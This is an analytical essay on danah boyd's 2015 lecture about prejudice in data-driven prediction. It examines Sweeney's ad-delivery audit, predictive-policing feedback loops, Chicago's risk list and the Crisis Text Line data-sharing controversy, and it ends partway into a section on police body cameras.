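# danah boyd's 2015 lecture "What World Are We Building?"

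## What did danah boyd argue in the lecture?

The American technology researcher danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, gave the lecture "What World Are We Building?" in Washington, DC, on 20 October 2015. She argued that computer systems that find patterns in records of human behaviour pick up the prejudices in those records, and that the resulting predictions give some people power over others. She thought that opening the systems to inspection would not be enough to hold their users to account.

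### The occasion

The Office of Communication, Inc., the media justice arm of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, hosted the talk as part of the Everett C. Parker Lecture series, which it has run since 1982. According to the United Church of Christ's *Social media scholar to deliver 33rd Parker Lecture* (2015), earlier speakers included network presidents, congressional leaders and chairs of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses American broadcasters.

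Everett Parker, the minister who founded the office, became known for challenging WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Rev. Everett Parker, who fought a TV station's racism, dies* (2015), the station showed African Americans only when police were arresting them. According to the United Church of Christ's *Everett C. Parker, the UCC's trailblazing broadcast reformer, dies at 102* (2015), Black leaders in Mississippi appealed to Parker after WLBT refused in 1962 to broadcast Thurgood Marshall, the lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court. Parker organised a study of the station's programmes, concluded that it was failing its legal duty to serve the public interest, and in 1964 asked the FCC not to renew its licence. The FCC replied that only parties with an economic stake could bring such a complaint. In 1966 a federal court disagreed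 and gave citizens' groups standing, meaning the right to be heard by the regulator and to appeal to the courts. A second ruling in 1969 stripped WLBT of its licence.

Parker died on 17 September 2015 (Free Press, 2015), aged 102, a little under five weeks before the lecture, so boyd opened by calling the occasion one of "celebration and mourning".

Her listeners came largely from the same tradition. The Benton Institute's *2015 Everett C. Parker Lecture* (2015) lists two other honourees, Joseph Torres of Free Press and Wally Bowen, whose organisation brought modern telecommunications to low-income people in rural areas. Activists like these were focused on access to the internet. boyd agreed that access was critically important, and asked them to think "a few steps ahead of the current fight".

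boyd was by then a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, the software company's research arm, as On Being's *The Internet of the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2015) introduced her, and the founder of Data & Society, a research institute that she had set up in 2013 to study the social effects of data-centred technology. She had studied computer science before turning to ethnography, the study of people through observation and interviews in their everyday surroundings. Most of her published work concerned teenagers and social media.

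### Two versions of the text

The full remarks are on boyd's website. A shorter adaptation, dated January 2016 in Data & Society's *Library*, appeared on Points, the institute's blog. The opening of the full remarks, which De Martin copied to a Politecnico di Torino mailing list in *MUST READ*, contains a tribute to Parker and a line in which boyd introduces herself as an ethnographer. The shorter text, Data & Society's *What World Are We Building?*, has neither and mentions Parker only in an editor's note. The two openings match from the sentence "It's easy to love or hate technology" onward.

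Early readers mostly passed the text along without arguing with it. On 2 February 2016 the biostatistician Thomas Lumley put boyd's passage on biased data on a statistics blog; Lumley (2016), in *Helpful prediction vs recycled prejudice*, added no comment beyond that heading. The Living Library, a site that collects articles, reposted the passage on data and power from boyd's *What World Are We Building?*

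### The terms

In the lecture, boyd used "big data" to mean both a set of technologies and practices for analysing large amounts of data and a promise that with more data we could solve all of the world's problems. She thought the promise had become the term's main meaning, and she directed her criticism at it.

Much of the analysis relies on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. A bank, for example, might give a program the records of several thousand past borrowers, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". The program adjusts the weight it gives to income, address and other factors until its guesses fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. It then applies those weights to a new applicant to produce a prediction, such as a 20% chance of default. This prediction is a statistical estimate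 based largely on what other people with similar records did.

Such a program relies on records, which may differ from what happened. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 residents carry illegal drugs in each of two neighbourhoods, but police search one neighbourhood three times as often and arrest 30 people there and 10 in the other. A program that learns from the arrest records will estimate a risk of 3% in the first neighbourhood and 1% in the second, although the residents behave alike. The estimates may still predict arrests accurately. If the police then send more patrols to the first neighbourhood because of its score, they create a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data it later learns from.

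### The argument, step by step

In the Data & Society version the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Technology mirrors and magnifies the society that makes it. boyd had hoped as a young programmer that the internet would break down social barriers, and gave up the belief that technology alone could do so. Her main example is a set of interviews in which teenagers explained the choice between MySpace and Facebook, two social networks, in terms of race and class.

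2. Data carry society's prejudices, and systems that learn from the data reproduce them. boyd cited the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements for criminal background checks. She also pointed to school discipline records and to arrests for drug possession, where Black men fare worse than white men who behave the same way. Nobody has to intend the result. Of her own generation of developers she said: "We didn't architect for prejudice, but we didn't design systems to combat it either."

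3. Predictions made from such data narrow the options of people who are already marginalised. The uses she named were personalised learning software, risk scores for judges, and credit and insurance scores. A high-risk label constrains what a person can do, and the constraint in turn raises the risk.

4. Unchecked, new tools almost always favour the privileged. boyd illustrated the point about power with a list that Chicago had drawn up of people likely to become victims of violence, which police officers used to try to scare them out of trouble. The same information in the hands of a social worker, she suggested, would be a different thing.

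5. Most prediction tools will be built to help, so fighting the harmful ones will not be enough. Crisis Text Line, a counselling service by text message on whose board boyd sat, used the same techniques as marketing and predictive policing.

6. Transparency, meaning that outsiders can inspect a system's data, code or workings, is not enough either. Whoever introduces a system must build in assessment, that is, measure what it does to people once it is in use. Her counterexample was the body-worn police camera, which American police forces were adopting quickly in the hope of accountability and, she said, without trying to assess the implications.

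7. People who care about social justice must therefore learn to understand technology, and people who understand technology must commit to social justice.

Steps 2 and 3 concern prejudice in the data, which better data or a corrected method might in principle cure. Steps 4 to 6 would stand even if every prediction were accurate and fair. boyd's clearest example is the work of Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft colleague who could predict from people's web searches, with what she called startling accuracy, whether they would be hospitalised. She said that contacting them would be creepy, but she doubted that doing nothing was ethical. A more accurate model would leave Horvitz with the same choice. Showing that an algorithm is less biased than the humans it replaces therefore answers steps 2 and 3 but leaves steps 4 to 6 unanswered.

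The steps also differ in how much support boyd gave them. For step 2, she pointed to a study and to well-known disparities. The modest claim in step 3 is that a skewed record gives a skewed score, which denies the person a loan or a lower premium. The much stronger claim is that the score is self-fulfilling. Establishing that would require comparing similar people who did and did not receive the label, and boyd cited no such comparison. She said she had learned the "almost always" in step 4 from experience, and step 5 was a forecast. The text covers step 6 only briefly and does not say who should do the assessing, by what measure, or what should happen to a system that fails.

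### Technical literacy as a remedy

boyd was more specific about education. The people who build and use data tools were not diverse enough, she said, and most American schools did not teach statistical or technical literacy at all. Fewer than 5% of high schools offered Advanced Placement (AP) computer science, a college-level course that ends in a national examination, and Black and brown students were much less likely to have access to it. "If people don't understand what these systems are doing," she asked, how could anyone expect them to challenge the systems?

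Access to computer science has widened since. The *2025 State of AI + CS Education* (2025), an annual report from the education nonprofit Code.org, found that 60% of US public high schools offered a foundational computer science course in the 2024–25 school year, up from 47% in 2019–20. Foundational courses include more than AP courses, so comparing the 5% and 60% figures overstates the change.

According to Langreo (2025), in *How to Get More Students Into Computer Science Classes*, 6.1% of eligible students were enrolled in 2024–25, slightly down on the year before. The gaps that worried boyd also persist. Small schools, rural and urban schools, and schools where a high share of students receive free meals are less likely to offer a course. Availability and enrolment seem to be higher where computer science is required for graduation. In the 12 states with that requirement, 76% of high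 schools offer the subject and 10.4% of students take it, compared with 58% and 5.3% elsewhere, according to the *2025 State of AI + CS Education*. This may be because states already keen on the subject were more likely to pass a requirement.

It is also unclear whether a term of introductory programming equips citizens to question a credit score or a police forecast, as boyd wanted. Only four states emphasised AI in their computer science standards in 2025.

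Parker's campaign suggests a further difficulty. His case against WLBT did not depend on knowing how a transmitter works. He had a study of what the station broadcast, and eventually a court ruling that gave the public a right to be heard. The study resembles the assessment boyd called for in step 6, but her remedies in the shorter text include nothing like the right to be heard. Without such a right, a technically literate public might understand a harmful system well and still have nowhere to take its complaint.

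### What was already in print

Parts of the lecture were several years old. boyd and Kate Crawford, a fellow researcher at Microsoft, had criticized big data in a symposium paper, *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011), and then in a journal article, *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012). *Critical Questions* defines big data as an interplay of technology, analysis and mythology. The technology is the computing power to gather and compare large data sets. The analysis is the search for patterns on which to base economic, social, technical or legal claims. The mythology is the widespread belief that large data sets offer a higher form of knowledge "with the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy", and the lecture calls this belief the "promise". The lecture's first step also appeared in the article, which opens with a line from the historian Melvin Kranzberg: "Technology is neither good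 nor bad; nor is it neutral."

The article mainly criticized Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, who had written in 2008 that with enough data the numbers speak for themselves. boyd and Crawford disagreed. Before any analysis, somebody has to clean the data, which means deciding which variables to count and which to ignore. Millions of records may still be an unrepresentative sample. A large enough collection will also contain meaningless patterns. One analyst, for example, had found a strong correlation between the S&P 500 share index and butter production in Bangladesh.

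These are mostly warnings to researchers about how they might come to believe something false. The lecture was more about the people an institution scores, who can be harmed even by a correct prediction, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods and their arrest records. The 2012 article also made political points, noting that marketers and insurers were already using such data and arguing that limited access to big data creates new digital divides. A commentary, *big data interfaces and the problem of inclusion* (2015), took up the point about divides nine days before boyd spoke. But those divides are between people who can analyse data and people who cannot. Speaking to Parker's successors, boyd talked more about the inequality between people who make predictions and people who have to live with them, which she said begins with machine learning from prejudiced records.

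## Do data-driven systems learn prejudice from people?

### What teenagers told boyd

boyd's first example of prejudice in technology had no machine learning in it. In 2007, in a small town in Massachusetts, she interviewed a 14-year-old white girl she calls Kat, who mentioned that her friends had all left MySpace for Facebook. In the version of the lecture at Data & Society, Kat says that MySpace is now "more like ghetto or whatever". Later she put it more bluntly: black people used MySpace and white people used Facebook. boyd went back to her field notes, found similar remarks from other teenagers, and concluded that the two sites had divided along racial lines during the 2006–2007 school year.

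She called this a digital "white flight", after the movement of white families out of American cities and into suburbs. She based the comparison largely on how people talked about the two sites. In the Connected Learning Alliance's *The Rhetoric of MySpace vs. Facebook* (2009), she wrote that people treated MySpace as an unsafe part of town and Facebook as a kind of gated community. She explained in a post that the technology site Vator republished that she meant the phrase to be provocative. In The Root's *MySpace to Facebook = White Flight?*, she told an interviewer that white flight is "not cleanly about race".

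Her first account had put class ahead of race. In *Viewing American class divisions through Facebook and MySpace* (June 2007), boyd wrote that teenagers from families that stressed college, who were mostly but not only white, were going to Facebook. Latino and immigrant teenagers were staying on MySpace, as were those whose parents had not been to college and those shunned by their schoolmates. By then she had formally interviewed 90 teenagers in seven states and analysed more than 10,000 MySpace profiles. She acknowledged that she had not picked her interviewees at random, had spent too little time in rural areas and the deep South, and could not sample Facebook profiles the way she had sampled those on MySpace.

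Interviews like these are good evidence of how teenagers explained the choice to themselves and to an adult. A questionnaire would not have captured Kat's discomfort as she spoke. But the interviews cannot establish how many teenagers thought as she did, or that race motivated them. In her conference talk *The Not-So-Hidden Politics of Class Online*, boyd (2009) quoted teenagers who preferred Facebook for its unlimited photos or disliked MySpace because its pages loaded slowly. Most often, they said they chose a site because their friends were there. boyd replied that friendship and taste follow race and class. That is plausible, but it makes her reading hard to refute, since almost any reason a teenager gives can then be attributed to race or class.

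The account of Craig, a white boy who said that the "higher castes of high school moved to Facebook", also calls for some caution. He wrote to boyd after she had posted her analysis online, and was responding to an argument about class that he had presumably just read.

### What a survey found

Eszter Hargittai, who studies differences in how people use the internet, surveyed 1,060 first-year students the same year at the University of Illinois, Chicago, a campus she chose for its diversity. *Using Facebook vs MySpace* (Hargittai, 2007) reports that Hispanic students were more likely than others to use MySpace and less likely to use Facebook. Students whose parents had not finished high school were also more likely to use MySpace, and those whose parents had graduate degrees were much less likely to use it. The differences remained after she controlled for age, gender and time spent online.

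The figures for Black students don't fit Kat's version well. According to the copy of the results in Abbott's *Whose Space?* (2007), 80% of them used Facebook and 58% used MySpace, almost the same as the 83% and 57% of white students. Hispanic students (60% and 73%) and Asian American students (84% and 39%) differed more. "Flight" also seems too strong a word for the white students. Only 89% of them used any social network site, so at least 51% must have used both Facebook and MySpace.

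College students are a poor test of boyd's claim, though. She had interviewed high-school students and thought the divide ran between those heading for college and those who were not, but everyone in Hargittai's sample was already in college. Facebook's own national estimates, which boyd discussed in comments published by Vator, fit her account better. According to these estimates, Black and Hispanic people made up a smaller share of Facebook's American users than of the population until about 2009. Facebook inferred users' race statistically rather than asking them.

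Two years later, Hargittai surveyed a new class at the same university and found that the differences had persisted. In *Popularity of Facebook and MySpace changes, but SES differences in use persist* (Hargittai, 2009; SES is socio-economic status), she reported that MySpace use had fallen from 55% to 36% and Facebook use had risen from 79% to 87%, but Hispanic students and those with the least-educated parents still used MySpace more than others did.

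Hargittai suspected that the history of the sites explained much of this. Facebook admitted only Harvard undergraduates at first, then students at other colleges, then high-school students and some company networks, and opened to everyone only in late 2006. People used it mainly to keep up with friends they already had, so a student whose friends had not gone to college had less reason to join. This admissions policy could produce a gap between groups even if no users were prejudiced. Kat's remark shows prejudice, but the split she described may be due as much to that policy as to teenagers' attitudes.

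### Sweeney's search for names

After discussing how people sort themselves, boyd turned to software that selects what they see, citing Latanya Sweeney's work on advertisements. Sweeney had searched for her own name and found an advertisement asking whether she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold background reports, and its database held no arrest record for her.

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) followed this up with an audit study, which feeds a system inputs that differ in one trait and compares the outputs. She took 63 first names that earlier researchers, or in two cases she herself, had linked with Black or white people. She then searched online for real people with those first names and collected 2,184 full names. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88% of those with Black-identifying names appeared to be Black, and 96%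 of those with white-identifying names appeared to be white. In September and October 2012, she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the news site Reuters, which carried advertisements supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's history each time so that earlier searches would not affect the results.

Among the main sellers of public records, only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest". The table shows its advertisements on each site. The Google figures also count ad texts that mention a criminal record.

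| Site | Names | Full names searched | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting arrest | Share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 835 | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 1,349 | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google | Black-identifying | 835 | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google | White-identifying | 1,349 | 66 | 53 | 80% |

Sweeney's best-known figure comes from Reuters, which showed far more advertisements than Google did. Advertisements there were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest for Black-identifying names than for white-identifying ones (60% versus 48%). She put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 0.1%.

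The differences between single names are much larger. On Reuters the word "arrest" appeared in 86% of the Instant Checkmate advertisements for people called DeShawn, 84% for Darnell and 81% for Jermaine, against 23% for Jill and 25% for Emma. These are extremes, and treating DeShawn and Jill as typical would make the overall difference look several times larger than it was. There were also exceptions, such as Dustin, a white-identifying name with 81%, and Imani, a Black-identifying name with 25%, though Imani's figure came from only eight advertisements. On Google, Dustin's share was 100%, but that was a single advertisement, and Emma's was 0% because Google showed no Instant Checkmate advertisements for anyone called Emma.

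Sweeney's Google results contain a bigger disparity than the one she emphasised. Instant Checkmate's advertisements appeared 366 times for 835 Black-identifying names and 66 times for 1,349 white-identifying ones, or about 44 times per hundred searches compared with 5. Most of the difference on Google was in whether the company's advertisement appeared at all, and less of it was in the wording.

### How clicks could teach a racial pattern

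boyd had an explanation for the result. Google did not set out to discriminate, she said, but it learned which advertisements people clicked, and so it was "trained to be 'racist' by its racist users". The mechanism she had in mind is real. As Sweeney describes it, an advertiser can give Google several texts for the same search. Google shows them equally often at first, then gives more weight to whichever text draws more clicks. Google earns money only when somebody clicks, so the rule suits both companies.

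Here is an example with invented numbers. An advertiser supplies two texts, "Arrested?" and "Located", for every name, and the system pools its click records by first name. People who search for names in group A, which belong mostly to Black people, click "Arrested?" 22 times per 1,000 views and "Located" 20 times. For names in group B, which belong mostly to white people, the rates are 18 and 20, respectively. The system starts by showing each text half the time. After every round, it multiplies each text's weight by its click rate.

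After one round, "Arrested?" has 52% of the views in group A and 47% in group B. After ten rounds, it has 72% and 26%. A difference of two clicks per thousand was enough to produce this gap, even though the system has no record of anyone's race and nobody at either company made a decision about race.

The example works only if the system pools clicks across names, because most private individuals' names attract too few searches for it to learn about each full name separately. The example also doesn't explain why people click, and the system records the same click whatever the reason. Some people may expect a Black stranger to have a criminal record. Others may be looking up themselves, as Sweeney was, and click because the advertisement alarms them.

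boyd presented clicks as the cause. Sweeney did not. She asked whether Instant Checkmate had supplied more of the arrest texts for Black-identifying names, whether the public had clicked on them more often, whether Google's practice of storing advertisements for quick delivery had played a part, or whether these had combined. She said that answering was beyond the scope of her paper. The company's founders told her that they had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, not first names. The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing about the study, also thought it unclear whether the bias came from the advertiser or from the people clicking.

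The uneven number of advertisements on Google is another reason for doubt. Choosing between two texts can change what an advertisement says, but it does not by itself determine whether one appears, which also depends on the advertiser's choice of names, the size of its bids and Google's rules for accepting them. Following a new set of advertisements from the first day could help separate the explanations. If clicks were responsible, the two groups of names would start with the same mix of texts and drift apart, whereas if the advertiser had supplied different texts, the gap would be there from the beginning. Sweeney's study found a racial difference in what people saw, and boyd was right to report it, but it is weak evidence that the system learned the difference from its users.

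### Are the results "just as biased" as the data?

boyd also made a more general claim, that biased data give results that are "just as biased". In the invented example the output was a good deal more biased than the clicks. Research on predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where to send officers, has examined this kind of growth in detail.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran one of the first such tests in 2016. They fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police forces. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that officers following the predictions would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although health surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs about equally. Lum did not think the algorithm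 was faulty, since it had found the patterns in its data. When readers objected that PredPol learned from crime reports rather than arrests, Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records were also the police department's crime reports. The test was a simulation, and no police force had acted on the predictions.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used the same Oakland data to work out how a feedback loop develops. Their model is an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood, in proportion to the crimes on record there. Each day someone draws a ball and sends an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer found a crime.

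Suppose the urn holds n_A balls for neighbourhood A and n_B for neighbourhood B, and an officer who visits finds a crime with probability λ_A or λ_B. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is then

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

The formula multiplies each neighbourhood's true crime rate by the number of balls it already has in the urn, although the crime rate alone should determine the result. If the two rates are equal and 90% of the balls belong to A, nine out of ten new crimes on record will come from A, so the mix of balls never comes to reflect the equal rates. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with 11%.

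Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, which started with 609 and 379 incidents. The first area had about 62% of the two areas' records. Based on estimated drug use, it should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

This is an extreme case, because the model learned only from crimes that officers found for themselves. Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the police have been. When the researchers gave the two kinds of record equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. Putting the Oakland figures into their equations gives the first area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. PredPol's own algorithm was less stable than the urn model, with predictions that swung widely from one simulated year to another, and it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many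 reports from residents.

The same paper has an example of bias shrinking. Before the system learns from the crimes police discover, the researchers discard some of them, and they discard a larger share in areas police visit more often. If one of two neighbourhoods gets 90% of patrols, they discard 90% of the crimes officers find there and 10% of those found in the other. They tried this on the busiest area and a randomly chosen one with seven recorded incidents. The busiest area had 99% of the pair's crime according to the records, but 61% according to estimates of drug use. With the filter, the simulation settled close to 61%.

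So "just as biased" does not hold as a general rule, because the same records led to a much larger error or to almost none, depending on how the system used them. The filter corrects for where officers go, but it assumes that they record crime at its true rate once they arrive. If they search Black residents more readily than white residents on the same street, the records will still be wrong after filtering.

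Bias against certain people can also become bias against a place. The PredPol algorithm that Ensign and colleagues tested used the time and place of incidents. An officer who is quick to suspect certain people may record a cluster of crimes at one address, and the algorithm then sends extra patrols that affect everyone who lives nearby. Removing data on race would not have prevented this, because the algorithm had none.

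### Compared with what?

A biased system may still be fairer than the people it replaces, who are often quite biased themselves. In a study published in 2003, from which Sweeney took many of her first names, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers almost identical résumés under different names. Those with white-identifying names received 50% more calls for interview. An employer who replaced such recruiters with a program that favoured white names by 10% would still be using a biased system, but would discriminate less than before. boyd's lecture does not consider this possibility. She compared data-driven systems with what her generation had hoped for, and rarely with the officials and clerks who would otherwise make the decisions.

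PredPol's founders did make the comparison, in a paper by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018). According to The Markup (2021), they used Los Angeles data and found that people of colour made up about the same proportion of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. They argued that the software was therefore no worse than existing practice.

That result is useful, even from people with a commercial interest in it, but it isn't enough to support the objection. It suggests that the software was no worse, but gives no sign that it was fairer. We would also expect equal figures if both methods were biased in the same way. Analysts who mark crime hot spots on a map generally work from the same police records as the software, and the same officers make the arrests afterwards. Arrest counts also leave out people whom the police stopped and let go.

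The feedback loop is not a reason to prefer human analysts either, because the urn model does not require a computer. A sergeant who sends patrols back to wherever they made arrests last week follows the same rule and gets the same result. Software adds a written procedure that people can test and alter, as Ensign and colleagues did with their filter. They could do this because PredPol's basic algorithm was public and Lum and Isaac had shared their code and data. Sweeney had no such access to Google's system and could only record what it displayed.

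## Who should use predictions, and what holds them to account?

boyd thought that even if a system made none of the errors described so far, its users could still do harm with accurate predictions. "Sometimes, it's not the data that's disturbing, but how it's used and by whom," she says in the Data & Society version of the lecture.

### A warning nobody asked for

boyd's simplest case is Eric Horvitz's predictions of hospital stays from web searches. She cited no paper for them, but a later one by Horvitz shows how such a prediction can work. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) identified anonymous Bing users whose queries suggested a recent diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, then examined the symptoms these people had looked up in earlier months. From the earlier searches alone, their model could identify 5–15%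 of the cases, while wrongly flagging 1 to 10 of every 100,000 other searchers.

Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer late, so an early warning could be very useful. But it would come from a company the person had never asked for medical advice, and some warnings would be wrong. An insurer with the same predictions could use them to refuse people coverage. Asking people in advance whether they want such warnings would remove much of what boyd found creepy, but it would not settle who else may see the predictions.

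### Chicago's list

In March 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people on a list of those at highest risk of gun violence. A person's score rose if police had arrested them with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first version of the list for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

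The department would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers had to construct a comparison group. Some people with high scores had stayed off the list, partly because headquarters staff used their own judgement. The researchers compared the listed people with 17,754 unlisted people who had a link to a homicide victim, giving most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest record and other respects. The listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, so the researchers adjusted for the difference statistically.

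Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than a matched comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. By the study's estimate, police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting. That estimate is based on only 9 arrests among people on the list and 5 in the comparison group, and shooting arrests were the only one of five measures of gun violence on which the groups differed significantly.

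The police department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If that is right, a model built to find likely victims had become a source of leads, which is the kind of change in use that worried boyd. Her description of officers trying to scare people out of trouble suggests a more definite plan than most districts had. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it.

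The list had another weakness, which would have affected anyone who used it. Three of the 426 people on it were among the city's 405 homicide victims that year. The listed people's risk was more than 200 times that of residents with no criminal record, yet 423 of them were not killed. Saunders and colleagues point out that such false alarms matter little when the response is inexpensive and harmless, but a great deal when it is invasive. A social worker's visit to somebody in no danger wastes a few hours, while extra police attention could do that person much more harm. This seems to me the best argument for boyd's claim, and it applies even if the police mean no harm.

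The list had grown to 399,412 people by July 2018, because the department now scored everyone it had arrested in the four years before the calculation. It could therefore include a driver arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim with no arrests. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. Every officer could look them up, whatever their duties. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were identified as gang members in the department's own data.

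The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants. Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model. When RAND published its findings on version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5.

### Giving the names to someone else

The RAND study did not test boyd's alternative of giving the same information to a social worker or community liaison. In one of the 22 police districts, a commander and someone from a non-profit organisation together visited people on the list, but the researchers could not tell whether anybody received services as a result.

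A trial in Johnson County, Kansas, comes closer. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, combined records from the jail, police, ambulances and the county's health services to predict who would return to jail within a year. Each month a mental health outreach team received 100 names from the top, middle and bottom of the risk ranking, without knowing which were which. A randomly chosen control group could still get the county's usual services.

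More than half of the highest-risk people in the control group were back in jail within a year, so the predictions were informative. Outreach was most effective for the people at highest risk, affecting their use of mental health care, ambulance calls and dealings with the criminal justice system. The paper's text gives 3,221 participants, but the figures in a table add up to 1,523.

These results suggest that predictions can do some good when mental health workers use them. We can't tell from these results whether the police would have done worse with the same names, because no officers received them.

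In policing, boyd worried about scores that were too high, but in Johnson County a high score brought an offer of help, so the people who lost out were those the model did not select. Among people who later returned to jail, the model had selected white people at a rate 50% higher than non-white people. Rodolfa and colleagues report that they could reduce this gap, with no loss of overall precision, by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

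Chicago has since tested offering jobs instead of police visits. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues (2023) studied 2,456 men at high risk of gun violence, whom either an algorithm had identified or people had referred. The programme offered an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habits of thought. It made no statistically significant difference to the trial's main index of serious violence. But among men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and victimisation by 43%. These declines were mostly among the referred men with higher predicted risk, so the outreach workers' referrals and the algorithm's predictions may each have reflected information that the other lacked.

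### Crisis Text Line

boyd's example of good use was the counselling service on whose board she sat. Crisis Text Line kept its conversations so that people could return to them hours or days later, and it soon found other uses for them. When more people texted than counsellors could answer, software ranked the incoming messages by urgency. It also prompted counsellors during a conversation. In a 2015 talk quoted by Eysenbach, in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, the cofounder Nancy Lublin said that the words "numbs" and "sleeve" meant a 99% match for cutting, and that the counsellor would then see a suggested question. Staff drew on old conversations to train new volunteers, and approved researchers could study copies from which the service had removed identifying details.

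boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, defends these uses, though not comfortably. The organisation learned in retrospect that its signals of urgency could be biased. She still thought it right to rank people by them, since somebody in the middle of a suicide attempt cannot wait in a queue. When the board discussed automating some of the conversations themselves, she refused outright.

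In 2016 Crisis Text Line's website promised researchers that it would "never ever ever" share data for commercial use. That promise was gone from the site by 29 July 2017, according to Reierson (2024) in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*. A for-profit company called Loris.ai was founded that November, and in January 2018 it received a licence to use the conversations with identifying details removed. Loris made software that helped customer service agents judge a customer's mood and reply. Lublin ran both organisations, and Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in Loris.

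Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Three days later, Crisis Text Line ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. The service said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

boyd had voted for the company. In boyd's account, some directors saw Loris as a possible source of income for a charity that struggled to raise money. Her own reason was that a company teaching these skills more widely might reduce the need for a crisis line. "Knowing what I know now, I would not have," she writes of her vote. She also chaired the board from June 2020 to the beginning of January 2021, when staff had raised serious complaints about the organisation, and she chose to deal with those before the contract with Loris.

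During the same period, she oversaw audits of the service's privacy and security, its data governance, and the ethics and bias of its data use. She found that "there is not a good roadmap out there for doing this work". Five years earlier, she had told her audience in Washington to build assessment into every system. She found it hard to know how to do this, even with a board seat, a budget for outside auditors and a career in the subject.

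### The argument over consent

Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer, raised the matter with the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which had published a 2019 paper on how the service shared data with academics. The journal published his criticism at the end of December 2024 and the replies in January 2025.

Reierson argues that a link to terms of service is not consent to research, least of all from people in crisis, some of whom are children. The data also included volunteers' words, and he knew of no terms written specifically for volunteers before October 2022. Trujillo (2025), Crisis Text Line's chief executive, replied in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that volunteers had had their own policy since 2021, and had already accepted a general one that disclosed that anonymised data was shared with researchers. She also wrote that the service had never made money from personally identifiable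 information or gained financially from Loris, and that every texter receives the privacy policy and must consent to it.

On this last point, boyd sides with the critics. She writes that terms of service are not consent, and that she knew at the time nobody would read them. She also thinks consent cannot always come first, for example when a counsellor calls the emergency services for someone about to die. That is a good reason to override consent in an emergency, but it doesn't apply to customer service software.

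The academics had a different defence. Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Authors' Reply* that university ethics boards had to review any research on the conversations, and that nobody on the service's data advisory board knew about Loris. The journal's editor, Gunther Eysenbach, accepted that the guidelines for academic sharing were sound, but thought the service's main mistake may have been promising never to share data commercially and then assuming that people who accepted research would also accept commercial use. The privacy group EPIC (2022) had gone further, arguing that removing names could not make the commercial use acceptable.

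None of these sources shows that Loris identified or harmed a texter. Critics objected to the use itself. This fits boyd's claim well, because the same messages were used first to train counsellors and later to train customer service software, and most critics objected only to the later use.

The Crisis Text Line case casts more doubt on the remedy boyd implied in 2015, which was to put the data in better hands. Crisis Text Line was a charity with a committee of outside ethics advisers, and boyd, a well-known critic of careless data use, was on its board. The committee had no say over Loris, and the charity later removed the promise from its website. A list held by social workers in Chicago could reach the police in much the same way, unless a law or contract prevented it.

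### Police cameras

boyd's example of a technology introduced on hope was the body-worn police camera. She said that "we're not even trying to assess the implications", which was too strong. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland had already published a randomised trial from Rialto, a small city in California, in which officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. The result was encouraging, and it came from a force of 54 front-line officers.

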